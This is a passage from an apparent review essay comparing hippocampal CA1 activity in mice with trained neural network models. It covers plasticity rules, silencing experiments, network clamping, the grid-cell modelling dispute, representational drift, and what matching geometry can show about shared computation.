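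Consider a mouse running at 20 centimetres a second. A CA3 cell fires at 70 centimetres, while the CA1 cell it connects to is silent. At 90 centimetres, one second later, the CA1 cell has a plateau potential. Three learning rules would treat the connection between them differently:

- Under a Hebbian rule, the connection does not strengthen, because the two cells were not active at nearly the same time.
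- Under BTSP, it strengthens after this one lap, and the CA1 cell may start to fire at 70 centimetres, before the place where the plateau occurred.
- Under gradient descent, the algorithm calculates whether a stronger connection would reduce the network's error. It then makes a small change in whichever direction helps, and repeats this over many laps.

*A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity* emphasises that BTSP depends on when the input fires relative to a gating signal from the entorhinal cortex, not on when the CA1 cell fires. Because BTSP has a long time window, faster running should produce wider place fields. A window reaching back two seconds would cover 40 centimetres of track at 20 centimetres a second, but only 20 centimetres at 10 centimetres a second.

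The mice on the belt showed these signs. New place fields appeared abruptly, after an average of 22.6 laps, with activity at that spot on only about one earlier lap. Fields tended to shift backwards from where they first appeared, and were wider if the mouse had been running faster on the lap when they appeared. Drugs that blocked either synaptic plasticity or plateau potentials reduced the over-representation. More direct evidence comes from *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, which reports stimulating single CA1 cells for 300 milliseconds each time a mouse reached the 90-centimetre point of a virtual track. In 32 cells from eight mice, the stimulation readily evoked plateau potentials and changed place fields.

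Backpropagation also coordinates changes across the whole network, which is its critical advantage over Hebbian learning according to *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*. In BTSP, the layer 3 input may provide some of this coordination. Grienberger and Magee found that this input stayed steady through a session while the formation of new place cells slowed. An error signal should have shrunk as the map improved, so they interpret the input as a target, meaning the activity CA1 should have. They propose that each cell compares this target with a signal of CA1's actual activity, and that a mismatch causes a plateau. The source of the second signal is unknown.

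BTSP and gradient descent may differ less than a comparison of their rules suggests. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes networks in which the outer branches of simulated neurons compute local error signals. The networks were first trained with a rule designed to approximate gradient descent, but the scheme was also compatible with BTSP, despite BTSP's long delays and limits on connection strength.

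None of the models trained on the two tracks used BTSP. Some of the splitter cells in those recordings were silent before they began to fire on one kind of trial, a change that BTSP might produce. The published data could show whether these cells began firing within a single lap.

### The same silencing in a mouse and a simulated circuit

Chadney, Guardamagna and colleagues (2026) came closest to a matched test in *The emergence of a novel CA1 spatial map requires direct entorhinal input*. They used light to silence the endings of entorhinal layer 3 axons inside CA1, leaving the entorhinal cells and the route through CA3 working. They recorded place cells with electrodes in seven mice with the silencing protein and four without it.

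Silencing the input made no detectable difference in a familiar environment. In a new one, the control mice's place cells rearranged their fields almost completely, and only 8% kept a map that correlated above 0.5 with the old one. With the input silenced, 23.4% did, so the resulting map was a mixture of the old and the new. This mixed map persisted when the mice returned to the new environment with the input restored, which suggests that CA1 forms a map in the first minutes and that the map is then hard to change.

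In two of the mice, the team also recorded from CA3, which rearranged its map normally. Sun and colleagues had suggested that CA1 may inherit its organisation from upstream, but here CA1 didn't simply follow CA3. Although this result comes from only two animals, and from an unfamiliar place rather than two similar tracks, it weakens the case for comparing CA1 with a recurrent network meant to represent CA3 alone.

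Chadney and colleagues then built a spiking model of CA1 with separate inputs from CA3 and the entorhinal cortex, and silenced the entorhinal input there too. With both inputs working, mismatches between them produced bursts of spikes, which triggered plasticity and a new map. Without the entorhinal input there were no bursts, and the model returned to the familiar map. Hebbian plasticity alone only strengthened the existing connections from CA3. The familiar map could return because the team had left a slight overlap (a correlation of about 0.2) between CA3's old and new maps, and many CA3 cells send input to each CA1 cell.

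The model explains how CA1 could keep part of an old map when CA3 does not. But the team built it to account for the mouse result and based the overlap on their own CA3 recordings, so its success does not confirm a prediction made in advance. The model also returned to the familiar map, whereas the mice formed a hybrid one. Incomplete silencing in the mice could explain this difference, because light scatters in tissue and the experimenters turned off the laser whenever a mouse stood still. They could check this by silencing only part of the model's input and seeing whether a hybrid map appears.

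### Silencing one layer of CA1

An intervention can also reveal differences between groups of cells. Esparza and colleagues found ring manifolds in both the deep and the superficial layer of CA1 in mice running on a linear track. When they changed the track's orientation, the manifold from the deep cells rotated and shifted in the state space, while the one from the superficial cells stayed more stable. Neither the rotation nor the shift appeared in a manifold built from all the cells together.

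Pooling deep and superficial cells can hide such a change. Suppose the activity of two deep cells traces a circle of radius 1, and that of two superficial cells a circle of radius 2. Turning the track moves the deep activity halfway round its circle and does not affect the superficial activity. The first two axes of a PCA on all four cells over both days follow the superficial cells, because their activity varies most, so a plot of those axes shows no change.

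Esparza and colleagues used chemogenetic silencing to test whether each layer had its own geometry. In this method, a drug inhibits only cells that carry an engineered receptor. *Chrna7Charly4_DREADDs_deep* (Esparza Ibañez and de la Prida, 2025) describes one of the protocols. The mouse went back and forth between the ends of the track on two days, and the experimenters turned the track 180 degrees in the room on the second day. They then repeated the procedure with the deep cells silenced. Silencing either layer revealed an independent geometry.

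A standard recurrent network has one set of hidden units, so it can match the pooled manifold without matching either layer. A better comparison would give the network two populations of hidden units and test whether they respond differently when the track turns. The silencing also has limited precision, because the drug acts for far longer than a single run and quieting one layer may change the inhibition that the other receives.

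### Clamping a network's activity

An experimenter can change the population activity of a network exactly. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) uses this control to test whether low-dimensional activity is enough to explain how a network finds a reward. The task copies one Nolan's laboratory had given to mice. An agent moves along a track at a speed that varies from step to step, and earns a reward by stopping in a hidden zone. A signal marks the zone on half the training trials. On the rest, the agent must keep track of how far it has come.

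The main network had 512 recurrent units and learned by reinforcement. After training, the first two principal components of its activity formed a loop that followed the agent's position. The researchers then intervened at every time step. With h as the network's activity, m its average and P the table of principal axes, they computed

z = Pᵀ(h − m), changed some entries of z to give z′, and set h′ = m + P·z′

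so that the network continued from h′. When they held the first two components at values for a place far from the reward, the agent didn't stop anywhere. When they held them at values for the reward zone, it stopped all along the track. The network therefore uses this loop to decide when to stop.

The loop alone was not enough for good performance. With only the first four components free to vary, the network still tracked its location but earned fewer rewards. It needed 15 components to collect more than 99% of the rewards, and more than 35 when the agent moved at speeds not used in training. The sixth component accounted for 4.1% of the variance, yet holding it at zero cut rewards on unmarked trials by 93%. Clamping components had similar effects across 92 successfully trained networks of different designs.

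Hawes and Nolan also changed the connections. They wrote the recurrent weights as a sum of simple patterns called modes,

V = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

where each mode converts activity along the direction b into activity along the direction a, with strength σ. They then kept only the strongest modes. Five were enough for more than 75% of the rewards, but the network needed at least 224 for more than 99%. At half the usual speed, a network with 128 modes earned nothing on unmarked trials.

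To find out what the weaker modes do, the researchers changed the agent's speed for one step. The location signal in the two strongest modes became slightly wrong but was correct again on the next step. When they removed all the other modes just before the correction, the error remained, so the weaker modes evidently correct mistakes in the location signal. In a two-dimensional maze, a network with 64 modes could earn every reward, but it represented its location less accurately and took less efficient routes.

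This network models the medial entorhinal cortex, which mice need to learn the original task, so its modes do not represent CA1's wiring. The result still matters for choosing how to analyse CA1, because a match in the two or three strongest components can capture activity that guides behaviour but miss what keeps that behaviour accurate. Testing the network at unfamiliar speeds revealed the missing part, and researchers could run the same test on mice on a virtual track by changing how far the scene moves with each step.

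Experimenters can stimulate a few cells in a mouse, though they can't clamp thousands. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, head-fixed mice had to wait and lick in one zone of a two-metre virtual track. The researchers imaged CA1 and used light to activate selected place cells, which altered the behaviour the mice had learned. This is direct evidence that activity in CA1 place cells can guide a mouse's behaviour.

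The effects of stimulating cells can be hard to trace to those cells. *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity* notes that hippocampal cells interact through inhibition and that the population tends to keep its overall activity steady, so changing the activity of some cells changes that of many others. Interventions upstream of CA1 have the same problem. In *Organizing the coactivity structure of the hippocampus from robust to flexible memory*, researchers briefly silenced CA3 while mice learned to associate a place with food. This later restored both the animals' memory for object locations and a looser pattern of joint firing in CA1. The change in CA1 might have improved memory, or silencing CA3 might have caused both changes separately. The experiment used only four mice with the silencing protein and two controls.

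### Changing the training instead of the cells

Training history is easier to match, because an experimenter can give a mouse and a network the same lessons in the same order without deciding which unit corresponds to which cell. University of Utah Health's *New Study Uses Neural Networks to Reveal How Experience Shapes Learning* (2026) describes a study by Jack Bowler, James Heys and colleagues that did this. The learner receives two stimuli, which are smells for the mice, and should respond only if they last different lengths of time.

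*Hippocampal time cell dynamics evolve with learning to reflect cognitive demands*, a separate study of CA1, describes the mouse task in detail. A trial has two smells, each lasting two or five seconds, with a three-second gap between them. Mice should lick after long–short and short–long trials but not after short–short ones. During shaping, the early stage of training, they get only lick trials, and on the first day they receive the reward automatically.

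In the Utah study, both networks and mice did better on the full task if they had first learned a simpler one. Poorly structured training led to specific, predictable errors in both. The networks' activity also came to resemble firing patterns in the medial entorhinal cortex rather than CA1. Bigus, Lee and colleagues (2024) had already linked this area to learning the task in *Medial entorhinal cortex mediates learning of context-dependent interval timing behavior*.

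Many kinds of learner benefit from starting with easier material, so a benefit shared by mice and networks is little evidence that they learn by the same mechanism. Shared errors are more informative, because different networks could make different errors. Because the task has no long–long trials, a learner can succeed by responding whenever either smell was long, without comparing the two. Adding long–long trials after training would show whether mice and networks had learned the same rule.

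### A matched test on the two tracks

No study has yet trained a network on the same maze as a group of mice, changed the same part of the activity in both, and specified the network's prediction in advance. Existing models often lack the part that an experimenter would change in a mouse. For example, none of the models that Sun and colleagues trained has a separate entorhinal input to silence.

The two-track task would still allow such a test. On far trials, researchers could stimulate the CA1 cells that normally fire on near trials in the grey stretch before the near zone. In the clone model, this is equivalent to moving the active state from the far branch to the near one. The model would then predict water in the near zone. When none came, its estimate should return to the far branch within a few symbols, because the near branch gives almost no probability to an unrewarded near zone.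 If mice use CA1 in the same way, they should lick at the near zone by mistake and still lick at the far zone. The recurrent networks might take longer to recover, so the timing of the licks could distinguish models that learn similar maps.

If the stimulation did not change the mice's licking, either the stimulated cells don't guide licking or the light failed to move the population into its near-trial pattern. Imaging CA1 during the stimulation would show which.

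## Why matching geometry need not mean a shared computation

Without a matched intervention, the case that a network computes what the hippocampus computes rests on the similarity of their activity. But among networks whose workings they know, researchers have found some that have similar activity and work differently, and others that do the same job with very different activity.

### One function, many geometries

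The simplest case is a two-layer network with no non-linearity. It multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden activity h, then multiplies h by the readout W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged because Q⁻¹ cancels Q. But the hidden activity becomes Qh, which usually changes the distances between conditions.

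Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the weights that solve a given task in such a network. In general, the task barely constrains the hidden activity. In one solution to a task about a hierarchy of items, the hidden activity forms the shape of an elephant, but the network makes no more errors than any other solution. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-agnostic. The solutions that keep the hidden activity and the readout weights as small as possible all have the same similarities between conditions, which the task determines, so their representations are task-specific.

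They also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its activity into a picture of two elephants without changing its answer for any training image.

Next they let linear networks move randomly among equally good solutions and compared the networks using standard methods. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably whenever one of the networks had a task-agnostic representation, even if both networks computed the same function. Linear regression was also misleading, because how well one network's activity predicted another's depended mainly on the types of solution. A task-agnostic network could predict quite well the activity of a network that computed a different function.

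The best reply is that brains and trained networks don't pick solutions at random. Braun and colleagues looked for a pressure that would favour task-specific representations. Noise in the input does not, and neither does the need to generalise to new data, but noise in the connections does. If the weights jitter, the expected error grows with

‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where H is the table of hidden activity in all conditions. Only task-specific solutions minimise this sum.

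This could help explain why CA1 separates the two corridors although prediction doesn't require it. An earlier section described two ReLU units with activity (10, 2) on near trials and (10, 0) on far trials, a cosine of 0.98. Readout weights of −0.5 and 5 turn these into outputs of +5 and −5, and the sum is 204 + 25 = 229. Activity of (2.24, 0) and (0, 2.24) with readout weights of 2.24 and −2.24 gives the same outputs, but the sum is only 20. That is the lowest possible value for units whose activity can't go below zero, and the two patterns are orthogonal. Noisy synapses might therefore push a brain towards orthogonal codes. The formula comes from linear networks, so it is only a rough guide here, and nobody has tested the idea on the two tracks. The dropout that Sun and colleagues used on LSTMs doesn't test it, because it doesn't add noise to the connections.

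### How much trained networks differ

Training narrows the range of solutions, but not to a single one. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reported that networks with identical hyperparameters reached qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a few classes. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) likewise found several internal structures for the same task and training objective.

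In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured the variation among 3,400 networks trained on four tasks, including path integration and comparing two pulses separated by a delay. For each setting, they trained 50 networks from different random starts to the same level of error. They compared the networks' dynamics using DSA, and measured the distance between their weights after reordering the units to match as closely as possible.

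Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights more different, whether the researchers added input channels, lengthened the delay or required a second output. This result supports Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, which holds that fewer solutions can satisfy a more demanding task. Larger networks and penalties on the weights reduced the variation in both dynamics and weights.

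On this principle, a match on a hard task is more likely to reflect a shared computation, because the task has few solutions. But the match is also weaker evidence of how the animal learned, since any successful learner would reach the same solution. The two-track task is easy by comparison, because a model has to remember one of two cues for a few symbols. It is therefore unsurprising that Sun and colleagues found several kinds of solution.

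There are two reasons to be cautious about this reply. When Huang, Singh and colleagues compared the networks' activity patterns with SVCCA instead of DSA, the same factors did not have the same effects, so a harder maze need not make geometry converge even if it makes dynamics converge. Ordinary networks may also agree because of how people train them. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes training each new network with a penalty if its activity could be predicted linearly from that of earlier ones. The resulting networks solved the same tasks without the stable states that ordinary networks use for memory, holding the information in constantly changing activity instead. Some did better than ordinary networks on difficult new conditions. Gradient descent seems biased toward certain solutions, and it is an open question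 whether learning in mice has the same bias.

### One geometry, many mechanisms

A ring of activity may come from a circuit's own connections, from another area or simply from the shape of the track. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) proved in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* that inputs can constrain such shapes. If m numbers are enough to specify all the input on a trial, and the network always starts in the same state, its activity stays on a surface with at most m + 1 dimensions (the extra one is time), whatever its weights.

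The string version of the two-track task has only two possible streams, near and far, so m is 0. Any network that starts each trial in the same state, even an untrained one, will therefore have activity along two curves that coincide until the cue and usually separate there. So an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a fork at the cue are not evidence of learning. A mouse, however, varies its speed from moment to moment, so the set of possible streams is enormous and the theorem puts no useful limit on the dimension of CA1 activity.

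The same work suggests a reply, because the weights do affect distances on the surface. In a network trained to attend to one of two signals, Pellegrino and Chadwick found that the surface gradually shrank along the direction of the irrelevant signal. Similarly, the existence of near and far strands is less informative than how far apart they run and whether they rejoin after the reward zones.

Even a detailed match between a network's representations and CA1 activity does not show that they share a mechanism. When Sun and colleagues lengthened the corridor, CA1 cells on near trials kept firing through the added grey, as though the circuit were staying in one state. A network would need its recurrent connections to do this, but real neurons may be able to do it individually. Saber Marouf, Reboreda and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic cellular persistent firing sustains hippocampal spatial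 representations during working memory*, found that persistent firing in the mouse hippocampus during a spatial memory task depends on TRPC4 ion channels in individual cells. This firing maintained the immediate representation of space, not the content of the memory. Blocking the channels on lengthened trials would show whether they contribute to the sustained firing there.

In principle, recordings could reveal the rule that moves activity from one state to the next, but this may take far more cells than anyone can image. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, argue that a few thousand neurons may be enough to decode what a population represents at a given moment, while predicting its path over seconds may require millions. In their simplified model of a circuit with two stable states, the error in the estimated dynamics is proportional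 to

τ / √N

where τ is the time scale of the process and N is the number of recorded neurons, as long as N is a small part of the circuit. A process that lasts ten times as long thus needs a hundred times as many neurons for the same accuracy. The mice's memory of the cue lasts for seconds, and Sun and colleagues tracked about 4,000 cells in each.

Grid cells are a documented case of similar activity arising from different mechanisms. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence that the brain uses these cells for path integration. In the leading account, cells tuned to both the grid and a direction of movement shift activity across the grid population as the animal moves. Connections estimated from spike timing fit this account. Standard recurrent networks trained on path integration can also develop grid cells, but in the networks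 examined so far, units that fire in parallel stripes performed the path integration, and the networks could keep track of position without their grid cells. Comparing firing maps alone would have counted these networks as a match to the brain.

### The dispute over grid cells

From 2018, several teams reported that grid cells appeared in networks they trained on path integration. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) explained the pattern mathematically. A simple task seemed able to account for a striking feature of the brain.

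In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how generally networks that learn to track position develop grid-like firing. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, units, training algorithms and output targets, and counted a network as a possible success if even one hidden unit scored above a threshold for grid-like firing. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grid-like firing.

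The grids depended on what the researchers asked the output units to do. They appeared when each output had to be active around one spot and suppressed in a ring around it, which researchers produce by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one. In one dimension, such a target contains a spatial frequency k with strength

F(k) = a·s·exp(−s²k²/2) − b·w·exp(−w²k²/2)

where a and s are the height and width of the narrow bump, and b and w those of the wide one. With the narrow bump alone, F is largest at k = 0, which means no repeating pattern. Subtracting a bump twice as wide and half as high moves the peak away from zero. If the narrow bump is 12 centimetres wide, the favoured pattern repeats every 78 centimetres, and doubling both widths doubles the spacing. In the networks, too, the spacing of the grid grew with the width of the target, so it was the programmer's choice and not a prediction.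 Real place cells vary in the width and number of their fields. When the team gave the targets similar variety, the networks tracked position just as well but had no grid cells.

The original modellers replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2022) that grids had appeared exactly where their theory predicted. They repeated the main claim the next year in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, adding the condition that firing rates can't be negative. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), the critics answered that this was a theory of the targets and not of path integration, since a shallow network with no information about movement also develops grids if it is trained on the same targets. Most of the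 critics' networks failed to develop grids even with settings the theory allowed, and one that succeeded did so from only one of three random starts. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) compared two of the theory's assumptions with place cell recordings and found neither likely to be true.

Dorrell and Whittington partly agree with both sides. They don't consider the sensitivity to settings fatal, because the brain could simply use the right settings. The targets trouble them more, since recorded place cells fit a plain bump better than one with a suppressed ring. But they also find that path integration matters, because codes optimised only to represent position produce grids in two orientations 30 degrees apart, which animals don't have. Adding path integration lines the grids up. On their account, the best path-integrating code that is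 efficient and allows position to be read out non-linearly has several sets of grid cells with different spacings, as the brain does. A reviewer's comment published with their eLife article points out that some of these models still have to show both what grid cells are for and which biological constraints produce them, and that a single match can't settle both.

Modellers of mazes have similar freedom, and the clone model's match with the mice already depends on the order of two input symbols. Every model needs assumptions, but it is a problem that readers usually see only the version that worked. If each of 20 versions independently has a 10% chance of resembling the data by accident, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Readers can judge this risk if they are told how many versions failed, as Schaeffer and colleagues reported.

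### Signals from outside CA1

CA1 could inherit its organisation from its inputs. Suppose each CA1 cell added up its inputs from CA3 with fixed random weights. With 4,000 such cells, the squared distance between two CA1 states would, after rescaling, typically be within about 2% of that between the corresponding CA3 states. Any model whose geometry matched CA3 would then match CA1 almost as well. Real cells have firing thresholds, which change distances, and the experiments of Chadney and colleagues indicate that CA1 doesn't simply copy CA3. Even so, a match with CA1 can't show where the brain computed this organisation.

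The hippocampus may not be the right place to look for the computation. The Transmitter's *Brain computes spatial location outside hippocampus* (5 November 2026) describes two preprints posted in September. In one, some mice born without a hippocampus or most of the neocortex could still learn and remember their way through a complex maze. In the other, an independent team found that typical mice carry spatial information throughout the brain.

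It remains unclear whether typical mice use the same circuitry as the mice born without a hippocampus, whose brains had their whole development to adapt, so the finding doesn't show that a normal hippocampus plays no role in a maze. The second preprint raises a more direct problem for comparisons with networks. If many brain areas encode position, a network that encodes position should resemble many of them, and a good score against CA1 would be little evidence of a similarity specific to CA1.

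Researchers can test whether a match is specific to the hippocampus by scoring the same model against several brain areas in the same animals. Rubin and colleagues found a contrast between CA1 and the cingulate cortex, which suggests that areas do differ once the analysis goes beyond position. A model that fits CA1 clearly better than it fits the visual or cingulate cortex would be more convincing as a model of the hippocampus. Sun and colleagues imaged only CA1, so their data can't be used for this comparison.

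### Representations that drift

In representational drift, cells in the hippocampus and elsewhere gradually change what they respond to, even when the animal's behaviour stays the same. Suppose one cell fires only on near trials and another only on far trials, and a month later they have swapped roles. The distance between the two patterns is unchanged, so RSA gives a perfect match between the two dates. But a readout that took firing in the first cell to mean "near" would now be wrong every time.

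Behaviour could survive drift in two ways. The readout might change along with the cells, as in the drifting networks of Braun and colleagues, whose output stayed the same while a decoder fitted to their initial hidden activity rapidly became useless. Alternatively, the readout might use only a combination of the cells' activity that doesn't drift. Dinc and colleagues simulated this in recurrent networks, where a few weighted sums of activity remained stable although almost every neuron changed its coding. A readout that adds up four cells, for example, gets the same total from (4, 0, 0, 0) as from (1, 1, 1, 1). Experimenters can look for such a combination by fitting a decoder on one day and applying it weeks later without refitting.

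Drift rules out matching a network to particular cells over long periods, but it can also serve as a test of population geometry. Braun and colleagues' analysis shows that the similarities between conditions keep changing as a task-agnostic network drifts, while a task-specific network preserves them even as its units change. Rubin and colleagues found that clusters of activity in mice kept their arrangement for eight days despite a large turnover of active cells. This looks more like the task-specific case, but the mice were on a plain track. Imaging mice for several weeks after they master the two-track task would show whether its geometry is equally stable.

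Drift could also be mistaken for learning. Sun and colleagues compared near and far trials within each session, so drift that changed firing in the same way on both trial types would not have lowered the correlation. Drift that affected the two trial types independently would have lowered it, but the rise in correlation at the start of the track is evidence against this explanation, as it is against noise.

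### Criteria for a strong match

A learning trajectory can exclude models that a final map can't. On the two tracks, it excluded three of the four models, leaving only the clone model. The test would be much stricter with more regions, because two regions can separate in two orders, three in six and five in 120. More regions would help only if the order were consistent across mice, and individual mice varied.

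Conditions that are new to the model are probably the most demanding test, because the modeller can't adjust the model to fit them. Huang, Singh and colleagues found that networks with the same training error performed differently when the trials were twice as long, so longer trials can separate models that look equally good on the original task. Models of grid cells in which connections between the cells sustain the pattern predicted that the relationships between pairs of cells would persist across environments and behavioural states, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that later experiments confirmed this. By contrast, they think it very unlikely that networks trained on path integration would have led anyone to predict grid cells if physiologists had not already found them.

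Using several similarity measures helps if they ignore different things. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ignore many of the same differences between representations, so high scores on all three are little more evidence of a shared computation than a high score on one. Adding a measure of dynamics such as DSA would exclude more networks that compute differently from CA1.

Models are scored against how well one mouse's activity matches another's, but a model can reach that standard for the wrong reasons. In work by Nayebi and colleagues, networks trained on path integration explained nearly as much of the activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex as other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks of this type had few grid cells and only one grid spacing. They suspected that the regression scores partly reflected dimension, because a network whose activity spreads in more directions gives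 the regression more directions to use in fitting the neural data. Across combinations of architecture and unit type, networks with a higher participation ratio, a measure of dimension, had higher scores. Other teams have found the same relationship for vision in macaques and hearing in humans. A useful control would be an untrained network with the same participation ratio. If it scores as well as the trained one, the score is little evidence of what training achieved.

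#### What one matching number excludes

Take the grey stretch before the near zone, and suppose that a model, like the mice, ends training with a near–far similarity close to 0 there. How much this excludes depends on what other mechanisms would produce. One alternative is that cells respond to the present view and also carry a fading trace of the cue. If the trace is s times as strong as the response to the view, and the traces of the two cues are orthogonal to each other and to that response, the cosine between near and far activity is

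1 / (1 + s²)

A trace as strong as the response to the view gives a similarity of 0.5, and one three times as strong gives 0.1. A low similarity therefore rules out a weak trace but not a strong one. The table compares five candidates, assuming that the trace starts at s = 3 in this stretch and halves over the 50 centimetres to the next stretch.

| Candidate | Grey before the near zone | Grey before the far zone | Start of the track |
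|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to the present view | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| View plus a strong, fading trace of the cue | 0.10 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Any two trial types drift apart everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discrete states that CA1 builds itself | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Discrete states that CA1 receives from upstream | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mice after training | near 0 | near 0 | high |

The similarity before the near zone rules out only the first candidate. Adding the similarity at the start of the track also rules out the candidate that separates everything. The similarity before the far zone is evidence against the fading trace, but a trace of the recent drink could lower the similarity there too, so a model with both traces would not be ruled out. The two kinds of discrete state give identical numbers in every column, so more positions or more mice would not help distinguish them. As the previous section explained,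 that takes an intervention on CA1's inputs.

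## What the comparison can say about cognition

In trained mice, CA1 activity in the grey stretch before the near zone differs between near and far trials, and so does the activity of a trained clone model. Researchers draw several conclusions from findings like this, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | On the two tracks | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A decoder can recover a variable | CA1 activity carries the trial type | A decoder fitted to some laps identifies the trial type on others |
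| The system uses the variable | The mouse licks or holds back because of that activity | Changing the activity changes the licking as predicted |
| Two systems run the same algorithm | Mouse and model work out the trial type by the same steps | Without refitting, the model predicts the mouse's errors, order of learning and response to an intervention |
| Two systems share an ability | Both can keep track of a hidden trial type | Both cope with new cues or a longer corridor |

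The claim about ability depends only on behaviour. A mouse and a transformer could share the ability even if nothing inside them were alike.

### From decoding to use

Even a simple decoder can separate the recorded population vectors, because they are almost orthogonal. It is less certain that the mice use this signal, since Bingman suspects that they could learn the task without an intact hippocampus.

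The closest evidence on use comes from a lever task rather than a maze. Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, gave mice one lever that delivered sugar water on 70% of presses and another that delivered it on 10%. The levers swapped probabilities without a signal after the mouse had chosen the better one 10 to 32 times. A mouse can adapt by Q-learning, which changes its estimate of a lever only after it presses that lever, or by inferring which of two hidden contexts it is in, so that an unrewarded press on the left also counts as evidence for the right. Inference described the mice's choices better than Q-learning did.

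The team then killed excitatory cells in the ventral CA1 of trained mice, at the lower end of the hippocampus. Afterwards, fewer of the mice's choices fitted inference, especially just after the levers swapped, and more fitted Q-learning. A similar experiment on the two tracks would silence CA1 in expert mice between the cue and the near zone. If the mice depend on CA1, they should fall back on the lick-stop strategy, which requires no memory of the cue, and start licking at the near zone on far trials.

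A lesion can show that an area matters, but not which of its signals matter. Mishchanchuk and colleagues also imaged 592 ventral CA1 cells in three mice and found that about 30% distinguished the two contexts. They trained a decoder to identify the context from activity during presses on the better lever, then tested it on presses on the worse one, where it scored well above chance. A decoder that had only learned to tell right from left would have got these presses wrong, because the better lever is on the right in one context and on the left in the other. Stimulating only the context cells would show whether the mice use them.

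### Orthogonal codes and abstract codes

A code that passes this decoder test is called abstract, and it differs from a fully orthogonal one. Take two places in the corridor, two trial types and four cells. In an orthogonal code, each cell fires for one combination:

- near trial: (1, 0, 0, 0) at the first place and (0, 0, 1, 0) at the second
- far trial: (0, 1, 0, 0) at the first place and (0, 0, 0, 1) at the second

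The change in activity from far to near trials is (1, −1, 0, 0) at the first place and (0, 0, 1, −1) at the second. These directions have a cosine of 0, so a decoder trained at the first place can't distinguish the trial types at the second. In an abstract code, two cells could signal the trial type and the other two the place. Activity on near trials is then (1, 0, 1, 0) at the first place and (1, 0, 0, 1) at the second, and activity on far trials is (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). The change from far to near is now (1, −1, 0, 0) at both places, so a decoder trained at one works perfectly at the other. But near and far activity at the same place now have a cosine of 0.5, so they are no longer orthogonal.

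After training, Sun and colleagues' mice had near–far correlations close to zero along most of the track, which looks more like the orthogonal code. Their published data could be used to test whether a decoder trained before the near zone also works before the far zone. Both codes could be called hippocampal, so a network may resemble the hippocampus in only one of these respects.

### Inferring an algorithm from a likeness

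Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, criticise the inference that a model does what the brain does because its activity correlates with brain data. The inference assumes that any model whose activity correlates with brain data does what the brain does, which Guest and Martin think nobody would defend if it were stated openly. The defensible assumption is the converse, that if a model does what the brain does, its activity should correlate with brain data. Under that assumption, a correlation alone doesn't prove a shared process, because a different process could also have produced it. Concluding that the process is shared is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

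They illustrate this with two clocks that have identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a chip. Both tell the time, but opening one doesn't show how the other works. The same is true of the earlier examples of networks with similar activity but different workings.

Guest and Martin also notice that researchers count matches in a model's favour more readily than they count mismatches against it. When an image-recognition network mistakes a subtly altered photograph of a panda for a gibbon, researchers usually propose changing the network or its training but still keep it as a model of human vision. They could be similarly lenient with the clone model. Its order of learning often failed to match the mice when water came before the wall pattern in its input, yet the match with the other input still counts in its favour.

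One reply is that scientists weigh evidence and don't claim to deduce anything. Guest and Martin don't recommend deductive rules for inductive problems either, but they hold that probabilistic arguments must also get the direction of inference right. The strength of the evidence from a match depends on how often wrong models would match too. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that the hippocampus uses the clone model's algorithm, and that the right algorithm would reproduce the mice's order of learning 90% of the time. If wrong algorithms would do so half the time, as they might when only two stretches of corridor can change places, a match raises the probability from 10% to 17%. If wrong algorithms would do so only 5% of the time, a match raises it to 67%.

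### Hidden-state inference as a general principle

Sun and colleagues go further and conclude that hidden-state inference is a fundamental computational principle, with implications for both biological and artificial intelligence. There is a good case for this, since the idea accounts for both CA1 activity in virtual corridors and choices between levers, tasks with little else in common. It also fits Tolman's cognitive map, which *The hippocampus as a generative model* describes as an internal model that predicts the consequences of actions. An animal that makes such predictions in a world where many places look alike has to infer hidden states somehow.

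"Hidden-state inference" can mean a task or a method. As a task, the LSTMs and the transformer performed it too, because they couldn't have predicted the water without distinguishing the trial types. Any learner that succeeds does this, so we learn little about CA1 by finding it there. Guest and Martin make a similar complaint about the idea that the brain, like a deep network, applies non-linear transformations to its inputs, which is true of everything the brain does and so doesn't explain anything in particular.

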